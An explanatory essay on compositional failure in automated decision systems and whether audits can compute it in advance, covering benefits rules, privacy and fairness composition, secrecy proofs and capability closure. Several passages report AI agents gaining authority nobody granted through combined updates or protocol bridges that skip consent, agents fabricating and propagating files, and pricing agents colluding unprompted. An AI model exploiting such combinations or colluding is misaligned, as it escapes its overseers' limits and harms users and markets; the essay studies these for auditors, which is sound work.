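# When reliable parts fail together: compositional failure in automated decision systems, and whether audits can compute it in advance

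## What compositional failure is, and what it would mean to compute it in advance

Organisations now leave many decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a benefit, to systems that combine data feeds, statistical models, written rules, software agents and human checks. Such a system can make a wrong decision even when each part does exactly what its makers promised. This is called compositional failure, and a small invented case shows how it happens.

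A benefits agency pays a supplement to people who earn no more than £1,200 a month. It buys an income feed that reports each wage payment on the day the employer makes it. It also writes an eligibility rule that adds up the payments that arrive during a calendar month, treats the total as that month's earnings, and refuses the supplement if the total is above £1,200. Testers compare the feed with payroll records and find every payment recorded correctly to the penny. They try the rule on a few hundred made-up claimants with monthly salaries, and it decides every case correctly.

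Now a claimant applies who earns £1,000 every four weeks. In most years that makes thirteen payments, or about £1,083 a month on average, so she qualifies all year round. No month is shorter than four weeks, so each of the twelve months contains at least one payday, and the thirteenth payday has to share a month with another. In eleven months the rule receives £1,000 and approves her. In the remaining month it receives £2,000 and refuses her. The error can also run the other way: someone on £1,150 every four weeks averages about £1,246 a month, which is over the limit, and the rule approves him in eleven months out of twelve. Neither the feed nor the rule has a bug in it. (Real claimants in the British benefits system have had trouble of the same family over their pay dates.)

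### The terms

An automated decision system is the arrangement of data, models, rules, software and people that turns inputs into a decision with effects on the world. Legal definitions are often narrower. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds federal departments, covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that settle only one step in a series or give a score to the officer who decides, but excludes plain calculations and straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. An earnings limit is similar to an age limit, so the Canadian directive might well not cover the agency's rule, even though the rule leads to wrong refusals.

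The parts can be of very different kinds. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that wants to automate its lending. A learning algorithm produces a model from past customers' transactions, the model turns a new applicant's history into a probability of repayment, and a further step turns that probability into a yes or a no. Each of these is a component, meaning a part that someone can specify and test on its own. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) treats every component as itself a system, down to the level at which further detail is no longer of interest. What counts as a component therefore depends on whose system is being described. The income feed, for example, is a component to the agency and a whole system to the company that sells it.

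A specification states what a component must do. An interface assumption is something that one component's design takes for granted about what another component does or sends it. The designers of the eligibility rule assumed that the payments arriving in a month make up one month's earnings. They were right for people on monthly salaries, which is probably why nobody wrote the assumption down. Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) described this problem in *Architectural mismatch*. They had tried to build software out of existing parts, and the parts' unstated assumptions about their surroundings clashed with the real surroundings or with one another. When they returned to the subject in 2009, software had changed greatly, but they still thought the mismatch an important concern. More careful specifications help, but they can't remove the problem entirely. *Risks Relating to System Compositions*,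 a column in Communications of the ACM, points out that specifications are always incomplete.

A compositional failure is a failure of the whole system that occurs even though every component meets its own specification. It differs from a component fault, such as a feed that drops the last digit of some payments, which anyone could find by testing the feed alone. It also differs from a specification that is wrong for every user. If an official had typed £1,020 into the rule's specification where the law says £1,200, everyone earning between the two figures would be wrongly refused, whichever feed the agency bought. A lawyer could catch that mistake by checking the specification against the law. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they judge correct service by what the system is for, which a specification can misdescribe.

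The defect lies in the combination of the rule and the feed, though one might object that the rule's specification was wrong because it omitted four-weekly wages. The rule would be right for everyone if the feed converted wages to monthly figures, and the feed would work well with a rule that averaged earnings over a year. But the line is not perfectly sharp, because the less the specifications require, the more failures count as compositional rather than as component faults. If the rule's specification had required correct decisions for every pattern of pay, the same refusal would have counted as a component fault.

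Safety engineers make much the same distinction between kinds of accidents. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson contrasts accidents that arise from interactions among components with those that begin when a single component fails. She argues that traditional accident models, which engineers devised for physical devices that break, explain interaction accidents poorly.

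Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, turned a version of the definition into an experiment. They studied AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, and in particular the memory, prompts, skills and tools around the model, which in some agents change with experience. In their illustration one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and another adds a bank account to the accounts which that group may use. Either update is harmless without the other, and together they give Bob the account. (For agents that pool their capabilities, *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this can happen even when neither agent could reach anything forbidden alone.)

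To isolate such cases, the researchers ran each task four times: with no update, with each of two updates alone, and with both. They kept a pair only if the agent was safe without the updates and both safe and useful with either one alone. They counted a compositional failure when the two together led to a violation that they could trace to the combination from the record of the run. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public test set for agents, 22 of 157 eligible pairs failed (14 per cent). On another test set, Agent Security Bench, 19 of 1,243 failed (1.5 per cent). Some failures needed three updates. On AgentDojo, 15 of 138 eligible triples failed although every update and every pair within them had passed.

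Much of the gap between 14 and 1.5 per cent comes from how the researchers chose tasks and assembled the pairs, and all the runs used one modest open model from 2025, so neither figure is a rate to expect in a deployed system. The result that carries over is that some combinations failed even though each update had passed a test inside the full working system, which is a harder test than the agency's feed and rule had passed.

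### Four ways in which components combine

In a chain, such as the pay case, the output of one component is the input of the next. A compositional failure occurs when an output that is correct by the sender's specification is not what the receiver's designers expected. A chain can also spread an ordinary component error, which is not a compositional failure. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI agent made up a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file with a name implying 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that a list had existed and become corrupted, and the whole group tried to recover it while humans kept telling them there had never been one.

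When one component checks another, the check fails if both go wrong on the same case, because the checker then approves the error. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) discusses the self-checking pair, a device common in safety-critical equipment. Two identical processors do the same calculation, and the pair shuts down if their answers differ. If both receive the same bad input, they agree on a wrong answer even though each is working correctly. Agents that review one another's work also tend to reinforce each other's errors when the design relies on their independent judgement. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this conformity bias.

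In a feedback loop, a component's output later returns to it as input. The loop fails when each round enlarges a deviation, even though every component handles it as specified. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives the example of two sellers' pricing agents. One raises its price by a dollar, the other matches it, each detects that the other does not undercut it, and prices climb even though nobody told the agents to collude.

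Components that share a resource or a data source can also fail together, either when it fails or when one component's use of it disrupts the others. Rushby describes how an aircraft's autopilot and flight management system used to run on separate computers, so a broken autopilot could send bad data but could not stop the other system from calculating. Modern aircraft run many such functions on the same machines, and engineers have to build barriers between them. AI agents often share an underlying model, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents with similar models are likely to be vulnerable to the same inputs.

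Sharing also matters to an auditor because it can let programs interact along pathways that nobody foresaw. Rushby divides unexpected interactions into unexpected behaviour along a known pathway and interactions along an unforeseen one. The pay failure is of the first kind, because it travels along a connection that appears on every diagram of the agency's system. When one program overwrites another's memory on a shared computer, the diagram of who sends what to whom may show no connection between them.

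### Three things an auditor might mean by prediction

An audit is an examination of a system against stated criteria by people who did not build it and do not run it. The auditors may be internal to the organisation or come from outside. In the usual corporate arrangement, as Caetano and colleagues describe it, internal auditors report directly to the board. Outside auditors include the external parties whom the Canadian government reserves the right to authorise under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive.

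An auditor who claims to predict a compositional failure may mean that she can compute it in advance, which is to derive it from a description of the components and their connections without running the system. She needs the specification of each component with its interface assumptions written out, a map of what connects to what, and a forbidden outcome, which is a result the audit has fixed beforehand as one the system must never produce. Suppose the forbidden outcome for the agency is refusing anyone whose earnings average £1,200 a month or less. Someone who earns *w* pounds every four weeks averages 13*w*/12 a month, and in the month with two paydays the rule receives 2*w*. The system therefore wrongly refuses an applicant in that month whenever 2*w* is above 1,200 but 13*w*/12 is not, which covers every four-weekly wage above £600 and up to about £1,107.

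Software can do the same for descriptions too large to work through by hand. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) reports on formal models of eight combinations of the protocols AI agents use to communicate. Of 43 security requirements on the combinations, 30 had counterexamples, which are sequences of steps that break the requirement. In one, unchecked output from a tool passes through the bridge between two protocols, and an agent ends up with more authority than anyone had granted it. Each protocol has its own gap, but the extra authority appears only when the two are connected. Whether a given product behaves the same way depends on how accurately the model describes it.

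A derivation can also reveal unstated assumptions. Rushby began his analysis of the self-checking pair with no assumptions and used a program to search for ways the pair could deliver a wrong answer. Each time it found one, he added the assumption that would exclude it, and he finished with four. One concerned a case he thought a simpler model would have hidden, in which the two processors receive different wrong inputs that happen to give the same result. This case is easy to exclude, since the processors can pass on their inputs for comparison along with their answers.

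The forbidden outcome itself cannot be derived. In his slides *Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby imagines engineers who verify every component and every property they require of the whole system, but still see it fail because of a property they had not thought of.

Prediction can also mean finding the failure by testing the assembled system before release. That requires a working system or a faithful copy, test cases, and an independent way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Flaws in any of these can hide a failure from the auditor. If her test cases include a claimant on £1,000 every four weeks but cover a single month, she will miss the failure eleven times out of twelve. If she works out the expected answers using the agency's own method of adding up the month's payments, she will miss it every time. The work of testing every combination also grows quickly. By Zhang and colleagues' formula,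 an agent with three kinds of component and *n* stored states of each has 3*n*² + *n*³ combinations to check, which is 1,300 when *n* is 10 and more than a million when *n* is 100. However, testing can expose a pathway missing from the diagram. According to Rushby, American aviation regulators certify whole aeroplanes and engines rather than their components partly because such interactions are so hard to foresee.

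The auditor may instead mean an estimate of how often the failure will occur. Reid and colleagues separate this from the question of what could happen, and it requires different evidence: failure records, trials whose inputs resemble real use, or a probability model with data to put into it. Suppose that the agency has 40,000 claimants and that 2,000 of them earn four-weekly wages in the dangerous range. Each of the 2,000 will get one wrong refusal in an ordinary year, which makes 2,000 errors in 480,000 monthly decisions, or one in 240. No specification gives the number of claimants in that range, so the agency would have to get it from payroll data or, if the supplement is new and has no claimants yet, from a pilot or the records of a similar scheme.

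## Proofs about which guarantees survive when parts are combined

An auditor can sometimes calculate a whole system's guarantee by adding up the guarantees of its components. But for some properties, two components can each meet the guarantee on their own and still violate it together. Computer scientists have proved both kinds of result, and which one applies depends mainly on the property.

### A guarantee that adds up

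Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any one of them. Publishers usually meet it by adding random noise to each figure. A release has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record, no set of results is more than e^ε times as likely with one as with the other. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, so one person's record has little effect on the probability of any result. The US Census Bureau and large technology companies have used the method, according to NIST, the American standards agency.

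If a benefits agency publishes ten figures about its claimants, each with a loss of at most 0.1, the total loss is at most 1. In general, *k* releases with a loss of at most ε each have a total loss of at most *k*ε. For two releases, the probability of getting both results is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Changing one person's record can raise each of these by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can raise their product by a factor of at most e^(2ε).

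Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, note that the differential privacy bound holds even if analysts do not coordinate and choose each question after seeing earlier answers. It holds because the definition requires each release to meet its limit for every database, every record and every earlier result. An auditor therefore needs only a list of the releases and the ε of each, and does not have to know how the releases interact.

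Privacy losses can be added up only if every release uses fresh noise, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose one office publishes the number of claimants plus a random number, and another publishes twice the number of claimants plus the same random number. Each figure is private on its own, but subtracting the first from the second gives the exact count. Fresh noise is therefore an interface assumption that an auditor has to check before adding up the losses.

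The total loss also grows with each release. Fifty releases at 0.1 can have a total loss of 5, which is very weak protection because e^5 is about 148. If the agency's rules cap the total at 1, fifty offices could each stay within their own limit and together exceed the cap. An auditor could compute this compositional failure in advance by multiplying the number of releases by the loss per release.

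### Fair classifiers in an unfair system

Dwork and Ilvento studied whether fairness guarantees survive combination as well as privacy guarantees do. They considered classifiers, procedures that accept or refuse each person, possibly with some randomness. Their main definition, individual fairness, uses a distance *d* between 0 and 1 to measure how different two people are for the task at hand. A classifier is fair if, for every two people, their chances of acceptance differ by at most *d*. The proofs assume that a good distance measure is available, though finding one is the main obstacle in practice.

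Two lenders each accept person *x* with probability 0.1 and person *y* with probability 0. If the distance *d* between *x* and *y* is 0.1, each lender is fair, because its two acceptance probabilities differ by no more than *d*. If the lenders decide independently, both refuse *x* with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so *x* has a 0.19 chance of getting at least one loan, while *y* still has no chance. The gap between them is almost twice what *d* allows.

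If two identical classifiers each accept one person with probability *p* and another with a smaller probability *q*, the gap between the two people's chances of at least one acceptance is (*p* − *q*)(2 − *p* − *q*). This is larger than the original gap whenever *p* and *q* add up to less than 1. Dwork and Ilvento use this to prove that, unless every distance is 0 or 1, some set of fair classifiers will be unfair in combination.

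Dwork and Ilvento apply the limit to whether a borrower gets a loan from anybody, because a borrower mainly needs one loan. By that standard the combined system fails even though both lenders treated *x* and *y* properly. I think this is the right reading for loans, but the argument depends heavily on it. If the limit for *k* independent decisions were *k* times *d*, the failure would disappear, because the gap can never exceed that. This bound has the same form as the privacy bound. But a publisher can decide how much privacy loss to allow, whereas *d* is a fact or a judgement about how different two people are, and applying to more lenders does not make them more different.

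More applications can eventually narrow the gap. If one person has a 0.5 chance with each lender and another has 0.1, the permitted gap is 0.4. The gap in their chances of getting at least one loan rises to 0.56 after two applications and about 0.60 after three, and it drops below 0.4 only at the ninth, when both are likely to have a loan. Most people apply to fewer than nine lenders or colleges. More applications don't help *y*, whose chance is zero everywhere.

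All these figures depend on the lenders deciding independently. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a 50% chance of approval from each of two lenders. If the lenders always disagree about Ana and always agree about Ben, Ana is certain to get a loan, while Ben has only a 50% chance. Each lender gives them the same chance, so testing either lender alone would not reveal the difference.

Classifiers for different tasks can also produce unfair results when they compete, even if each is fair on its own. Suppose an employer and a shop bid for the only advertising space on a web page. The employer bids to show a job advertisement to Ana and Ben, who are equally qualified, with probability 0.5 each. The shop, which always outbids the employer, bids for Ana with probability 0.6 and for Ben with probability 0.2, which is fair if they differ enough as shoppers. Ana then sees the job advertisement with probability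 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and Ben with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no rule for settling such contests prevents this unfairness for all fair classifiers.

They also simulated 100 students who could be invited to either a seminar or a free pizza lunch, but not both. When the pizza invitation always took priority, about a fifth of all pairs of students had chances of a seminar invitation that differed by more than their qualifications allowed. The excess averaged 0.07, and the largest excess in each run of the simulation averaged about 0.39. The students were invented, so these numbers are weak evidence about real advertising, but they suggest that the failures also occur outside carefully chosen cases.

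### When group averages mislead

Many organisations instead measure fairness between groups, because this doesn't require a distance for every pair of people. A common requirement is that comparably qualified people have the same average chance of acceptance in every group. Dwork and Ilvento give an example in which everyone in one group has a chance of 0.75, while half of the other group have a chance of 1 and half have 0.5, so both groups average 0.75. After two independent attempts, everyone in the first group has a 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375 chance of being accepted at least once. In the second group, half still have a chance of 1 and the rest have 0.75, so the average is 0.875.

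The groups are no longer equal, but no two people are treated more differently than before. Dwork and Ilvento treat this failure as something of a technicality and worry more about the reverse case, in which the averages look fine but a smaller group loses out. Suppose shops bid so heavily for new mothers that these women never see an employer's job advertisements. The employer notices that too few women see its advertisements and raises its bids for all women. The overall rates for men and women become equal, but only because women without young children now see more of the advertisements. The employer may not be allowed to collect data on who is a parent, so its own audit could easily miss the problem.

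### Repairs and what they cost

For the contest over a single slot, Dwork and Ilvento propose a lottery. The platform first picks one advertiser at random, with the same odds for every user, and then runs only that advertiser's classifier. If the employer wins with probability 0.5, each user's chance of seeing the job advertisement is half what it would be without competition, and so is the gap between any two users' chances. The advertisers don't have to cooperate or share anything, but many slots stay empty. In the simulation, the lottery reduced the expected benefit by about half, or by about 40 per cent once the researchers had made the classifiers more generous.

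A different repair deals with fixed quotas. A bank with a limited number of loans may score every application fairly but still disadvantage people late in the alphabet if it works through the applications in alphabetical order, because the loans can run out before it reaches them. Dwork and Ilvento instead shuffle the list at random, then apply the classifier to one person at a time until the quota is filled. If the number of people left falls to the number of places left, they accept everyone remaining. They prove that this procedure is fair for any classifier that is fair on its own.

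Sometimes no repair is necessary. Suppose the existing lenders are fair as a group and give everyone at least an even chance of a loan from at least one of them. If a new, independent lender is also fair and gives everyone at least an even chance, the enlarged group is fair. An applicant's chance of being refused by everyone is the chance that all the existing lenders refuse times the chance that the new lender refuses, and neither chance is above one half. Because of fairness, each chance differs between two people by at most *d*, so the product differs by at most *d*/2 + *d*/2 = *d*. An auditor can quickly check the even-chance condition.

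A component can also look unfair on its own but be right for its place in the system. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a school where football trials come before orchestra auditions and nobody may do both. Suppose Ana and Ben play the violin equally well, but Ben makes the football team half the time and so reaches the audition only half the time. If the orchestra also hears Ana only half the time, they have equal chances of a place. An auditor who examined only the orchestra would conclude that it discriminates against Ana. Dwork and Ilvento suggest that classifiers should come with a description of the inputs and ordering they are built for. This is close to what engineers call a contract, which is a guarantee that holds if a component's surroundings meet stated assumptions.

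### Two systems that leak only when connected

Computer security researchers had run into the same difficulty thirty years earlier. They wanted military systems in which users with low clearance could learn nothing about what users with high clearance typed in. One version of this requirement is that whatever a low-clearance user sees must be consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, found that connecting two systems that each meet a requirement of this type can produce a system that does not.

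*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote, illustrates this with two machines. Machine A receives secret messages, sends others at unpredictable times, and counts them all. At some point it sends a public "stop" signal and then publicly displays whether the count so far is odd or even. This leaks nothing to a user who sees only the public signals, because the outgoing messages could have made the count odd or even whatever secret messages came in. Machine B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it.

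When the two machines are connected so that each one's secret outputs go to the other and A's stop signal goes to B, every message between them adds one to both counts. If no secret message arrives from outside, the counts agree, and the machines display the same word. If a single message enters A from outside, the counts differ by one, and the machines display different words. A low user who sees "odd" on one machine and "even" on the other therefore knows that someone has sent a secret input. Alone, either machine could have hidden that input by sending an extra message, but now the other machine counts the extra message too.

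The machines may already have been leaking a little before anyone connected them, because the requirement concerns only what is possible, and a secret input could still have made "odd" more or less likely. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, considers this for another of McCullough's examples and shows that a connection can create a leak where there was none. When each of two systems receives an order to cancel its secret work, it displays "nothing to cancel" half the time if no work is waiting, and never if some is. If each system clears its work faster than a hidden spy program can submit more, no work is ever waiting, so the display carries no information about the spy's activity.

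When the systems are connected in a loop, they pass the secret work back and forth, so one of them always has some. The two displays never both read "nothing to cancel" if the spy program submits work, but they both do a quarter of the time if it submits none. A low user watching the displays can thus receive about a sixth of a bit each time, even though neither system leaks any information on its own.

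McLean concludes that the loop causes the failure, since the same requirement survives when one system only feeds another. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference, a requirement of this family, survives any connection without feedback, and they gave a way to preserve it with feedback. An auditor concerned about secrecy can therefore start by looking for loops in the system diagram. The same check does not work for fairness, which failed in the earlier example even though the two lenders never exchanged information.

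Another approach is to require a stricter property of each component. With the odd and even machines, B has no time to send a balancing message if a secret one arrives just before the stop signal. McCullough devised a property called restrictiveness, which forbids secret inputs from changing anything that affects what low users see later. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) showed that connecting restrictive systems always produces a restrictive system.

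Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993), in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems*, warned that properties this strict may require too much of the components. McLean's alternative, separability, is simpler than restrictiveness and still holds when components are connected in loops, but it suits only systems in which low users' actions never affect the inputs and outputs on high users' channels. High users may still read low users' channels directly, but the system could not, for example, record low users' actions in an audit file and send that file out on a high user's channel.

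The formal models of combined agent protocols mentioned earlier suggest that AI agents face the same problem. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) modelled such protocols joined by bridges, which are programs that pass requests from one protocol to another. Most of the security requirements they set for the combinations failed, in ways that analysing each protocol separately would not have revealed. For instance, one protocol may require a user's consent before a sensitive operation, but a request can avoid that step by going through another protocol that doesn't require consent. The models were small and the findings are preliminary. Many of the protocols also had security gaps of their own, so they are less clear evidence of compositional failure than McCullough's machines, which had none.

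### What separates the properties that combine

McLean partly explains why some guarantees survive when parts are combined and others don't. Some properties, such as "this machine never prints a password", can be checked on each run separately. If such a property holds for every run the machine could have, it still holds after the machine is connected to others, because a connection can only reduce the set of possible runs. Secrecy, however, requires that other runs were possible, so that a user with low clearance can't tell which one took place, and a connection may remove the runs that kept the user uncertain. For the same reason, a programmer can break secrecy by replacing a random choice with a fixed one, even though the specification allowed either.

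This explanation is incomplete, because differential privacy also compares a range of possible results, yet it combines very well. Its guarantee for each release holds whatever the other releases reveal, and the parts' figures are enough to calculate a limit for the whole. Restrictiveness likewise holds at every moment and after every input, so another machine can't break it by interfering at a bad time. With group fairness, the parts' figures aren't enough to calculate a limit for the whole, because two groups with the same average can have different averages after another round. Individual fairness fails in the advertising contest because the result depends on how the shop treats Ana and Ben, which the employer's fairness doesn't limit.

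An auditor can work out what evidence she needs by first asking whether the property she is checking survives when components are combined. If it does, the components' certificates may be enough, and she can spend her time checking the theorem's conditions, such as fresh noise. If it does not, further testing of individual components will not settle the question, and she has to find out how they connect and whether their decisions are independent.

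She may still be able to compute the answer. The lenders' 0.19 took one line of arithmetic, and she can work out forbidden combinations of capabilities from a list of what each component adds. The negative theorems also prove only that some combinations of sound components fail. To find out whether the lenders or machines she is examining are among them, she needs their actual probabilities and connections, which she has to get from the people who run the system.

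## Computing forbidden combinations from a list of capabilities

An auditor who knows how components connect can write the connections as rules and have a program compute what follows from them. Cosimo Spera of Minerva CQ made the most direct claim that this can reveal compositional failures in advance. Spera set out the method in *Safety is Non-Compositional* in March 2026 and built on it in two more papers that month. The central calculation is sound and fast, but several related claims are wrong, and an auditor who relied on them could miss forbidden combinations.

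A capability is something that a program or an agent can do or obtain, such as reading tax records. A rule takes one or more capabilities as inputs and adds another as its output only when all the inputs are present. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) defines the closure of a starting set as the smallest set that contains the starting set and the output of every rule whose inputs it contains. Applying the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new produces the closure. A starting set is safe if its closure includes no forbidden outcome.

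An example with three capabilities, *u*, *v* and *f*, is enough to prove that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. Suppose *f* is forbidden and the only rule produces *f* from *u* and *v* together. The closure of {*u*} is {*u*}, because the rule also requires *v*, and the closure of {*v*} is {*v*} for the same reason, so both sets are safe. But the closure of {*u*, *v*} is {*u*, *v*, *f*}, so their union is unsafe.

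Two safe sets of capabilities can become unsafe together only if some rule has joint inputs. If every rule had a single input, anything reachable from the combined set would trace back to one starting capability, and whichever set held that capability could have reached the same thing alone. Spera also says that any system with joint-input rules will have safe sets that become unsafe together, which is too strong. A rule that turns an address and a letter into a posted letter does no harm unless posting the letter is forbidden or leads to something that is. The auditor can therefore concentrate on the joint-input rules that lead, directly or through other rules, to a forbidden outcome.

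The more inputs such a rule has, the more ways two separately approved agents can satisfy it together. *Safety as Computation* (Spera, 2026) gives the number as at least 2^(*k*−1) − 1 for a rule with *k* inputs, which is the number of ways to divide the inputs between two agents so that each has at least one. This minimum is 3 for a rule with three inputs and 15 for a rule with five.

### An unverified debt, step by step

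Suppose the benefits agency wants to recover overpayments of its supplement for people who earn no more than £1,200 a month. It has three capabilities. It can match its claims to annual income totals from the tax office, estimate monthly income by dividing an annual total by twelve, and issue repayment demands without review by an officer.

One claimant earned £3,000 a month for six months, lost her job, and claimed the supplement for the other six. Her annual total was £18,000, so the agency estimates that she earned £1,500 every month. She therefore appears to have been over the limit the whole time she was claiming, although she owes nothing.

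The auditor writes two rules. Under the calculation rule, record matching and income estimates together produce an unverified debt figure. Under the demand rule, that figure and the capability to issue demands without review together produce a demand for an unverified debt, which she forbids.

No two of the three capabilities can produce it. If the agency matches records and estimates incomes but has officers review every demand, it will calculate the false figure, but an officer will ask for payslips before the demand goes out. If it matches records and issues demands automatically but makes no estimates, it has no monthly income to compare with the limit. If it makes estimates and issues demands automatically but does not match records, it cannot connect an estimate to a claim.

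The closure algorithm in *Safety is Non-Compositional* uses a queue of capabilities to process and, for each rule, a count of the inputs still missing. With all three capabilities in the starting set, it runs as follows.

| Capability processed | Missing from calculation rule | Missing from demand rule | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 2 | the three starting capabilities |
| Record matching | 1 | 2 | nothing |
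| Income estimates | 0 | 2 | unverified debt figure |
| Demands without review | 0 | 1 | nothing |
| Unverified debt figure | 0 | 0 | demand for an unverified debt |
| Demand for an unverified debt | 0 | 0 | nothing |

The queue is now empty and the closure contains the forbidden demand. If the auditor starts with only record matching and income estimates, the algorithm derives the debt figure and stops, because the demand rule lacks an input. If the auditor starts with either of the other two pairs, the algorithm derives nothing new. The three capabilities therefore form a minimal unsafe set, meaning that together they are enough to produce a forbidden outcome, but not if any one is removed.

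Each capability passes through the queue once, and each rule's count falls at most once for each of its inputs. The running time is therefore proportional to *n* + *mk*, where *n* is the number of capabilities, *m* the number of rules, and *k* the largest number of inputs in any rule. For 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules with up to five inputs each, that is about 51,000 basic steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

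When the agency adds a rule, the auditor doesn't have to start again. If the system can't yet reach all the new rule's inputs, the closure stays the same. If it can, the algorithm continues from the new output. Removing a rule takes more care, because another rule may still supply the same output. Spera claims to prove, with a family of examples, that updating the paper's fuller audit report in this way can be *n* times faster than recomputing it, because recomputation has to rank about *n* capabilities again. But the paper defines the ranking to cover only capabilities the system can't yet reach, and in these examples the system can reach all of them, so there is nothing to rank.

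### What fault trees already did

Safety engineers have used diagrams with the same logic since the early 1960s. According to Ericson (1999), H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs developed fault tree analysis for the US Air Force to evaluate the launch control system of its Minuteman missiles. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for the company's aircraft designers, dates the technique to 1962. The analyst starts with one undesired event and works down through the events that could cause it. An AND gate produces its output only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate produces its output if any one does.

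Each of Spera's rules with joint inputs translates into an AND gate, and two rules with the same output form an OR gate. In the debt case, the forbidden demand is the top event. Below it, one AND gate joins the debt figure to demands without review, and another joins record matching to income estimates. Fault tree analysts call a minimal unsafe set a minimal cut set. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for staff and contractors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains how to find these sets and describes computer programs that do this.

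A fault tree can include events that are not faults. In one of Boeing's examples, an aircraft leaves the runway because of a failed antiskid unit, a slippery surface and a severe crosswind, and only the antiskid unit is broken. A tree in which every component works as specified would be a small extension of this example.

Spera's method differs from a fault tree in some useful ways. Boeing tells analysts to give each tree a single top event, but one list of rules in Spera's method can cover any number of forbidden outcomes. The auditor also computes the closure upwards from the capabilities a group of agents holds, and so can test a new group without drawing a new tree. Finally, the rules may form loops in which two capabilities help to produce each other, which an ordinary fault tree does not allow.

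Spera concedes that the link between joint-input rules and a simple kind of logical formula is classical. Spera also proves that the whole framework is equivalent to the simplest form of Datalog, a database query language, and concludes that capability safety "does not require a new computational theory". The paper containing that proof surveys related work in databases, machine learning, planning and AI safety but does not mention fault trees. *Safety is Non-Compositional* claims to give the first formal proof that combining safe systems can produce an unsafe one when capabilities have joint dependencies. That claim is narrow, since McCullough found the same kind of failure for secrecy in 1988 and any AND gate with two harmless inputs illustrates it. The new contribution is mainly the application to AI agents that pool their tools.

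### Testing one set and listing them all

A closure run shows whether one starting set is safe. A complete list of minimal unsafe sets would show this for every starting set, because a starting set is unsafe exactly when it contains a minimal unsafe set. Spera claims that even testing whether a given set *B* is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, which would put it among the problems that most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can solve.

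The test is easy. The auditor runs the closure once on *B* to confirm that it is unsafe, then removes each member in turn and runs the closure on the rest to confirm that it is safe. She doesn't need to remove two or more members at a time, because every smaller subset lies inside one she has already tested, and a subset of a safe set is safe. The debt case takes four runs, and in general the test takes one more run than *B* has members. If the problem were coNP-complete, this procedure would prove that P equals NP, which is still an open question.

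The mistake comes from a related problem. Given several groups of items, a minimal transversal is a set that includes at least one item from every group, but would miss a group if any item were removed. Spera's proof assumes that checking whether a set is a minimal transversal is hard, and attributes this to a 1995 paper by Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob. But this check is easy too, for the same reason. Each item can be removed in turn to see whether the remaining items miss a group. Computer scientists have struggled instead with listing all the minimal transversals, or telling whether a list is complete.

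Listing the minimal unsafe sets is also the computationally demanding part for an auditor. Suppose a forbidden outcome requires 20 steps, and each step has its own two suppliers, either of which can provide it. Any choice of one supplier per step is a minimal unsafe set, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, of them, although 41 rules describe the entire system. With 30 steps there would be more than a billion.

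An auditor seldom needs the whole list of forbidden combinations. Spera proposes computing it once and comparing every new group of agents with it. In the 20-step system, that could mean a million comparisons, while one closure run on the group's combined capabilities gives the same answer after going through 41 rules. The list is useful when it is short, because it shows the agency which capabilities to keep apart.

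The time needed to produce the list depends on what may appear in it. Spera, again citing Eiter and Gottlob's 1995 paper, says this time grows only polynomially with the length of the list. But in a later paper, *New Results on Monotone Dualization and Generating Hypergraph Transversals*, Eiter, Gottlob and Makino still described the associated decision problem as a prominent open one.

If the sets may include intermediate results such as the debt figure, a simple procedure does achieve the speed that Spera claims. The auditor starts a list with one set, which contains only the forbidden outcome. She then takes any set on the list, replaces one member with the inputs of a rule that produces it, removes any members no longer needed, and adds the result unless it contains a set already listed. She repeats this until no replacement gives a new set. In the debt case, the first set contains only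 the demand, the second pairs the debt figure with demands without review, and the third contains the three original capabilities. But including intermediate results makes the list longer, and in the 20-step system it has about 3.5 billion entries.

A fault tree analyst usually wants only sets of starting capabilities, such as the suppliers. This task includes listing minimal transversals as a special case, in which any supplier in a group can provide a given step and an unsafe set must include at least one supplier from every group. The difficulty arises when the same supplier can provide several steps, so that the groups overlap. *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa, 2026) proves that no algorithm can list minimal transversals in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and the list, unless a widely used assumption about the difficulty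 of logical puzzles is false. The AI model GPT-6 Astra first found the proof, and the three researchers then reconstructed and checked it. The best known algorithm is not drastically slower than polynomial, so in practice the length of the list is likely to limit an audit first.

### Gains that grow, and a map with gaps

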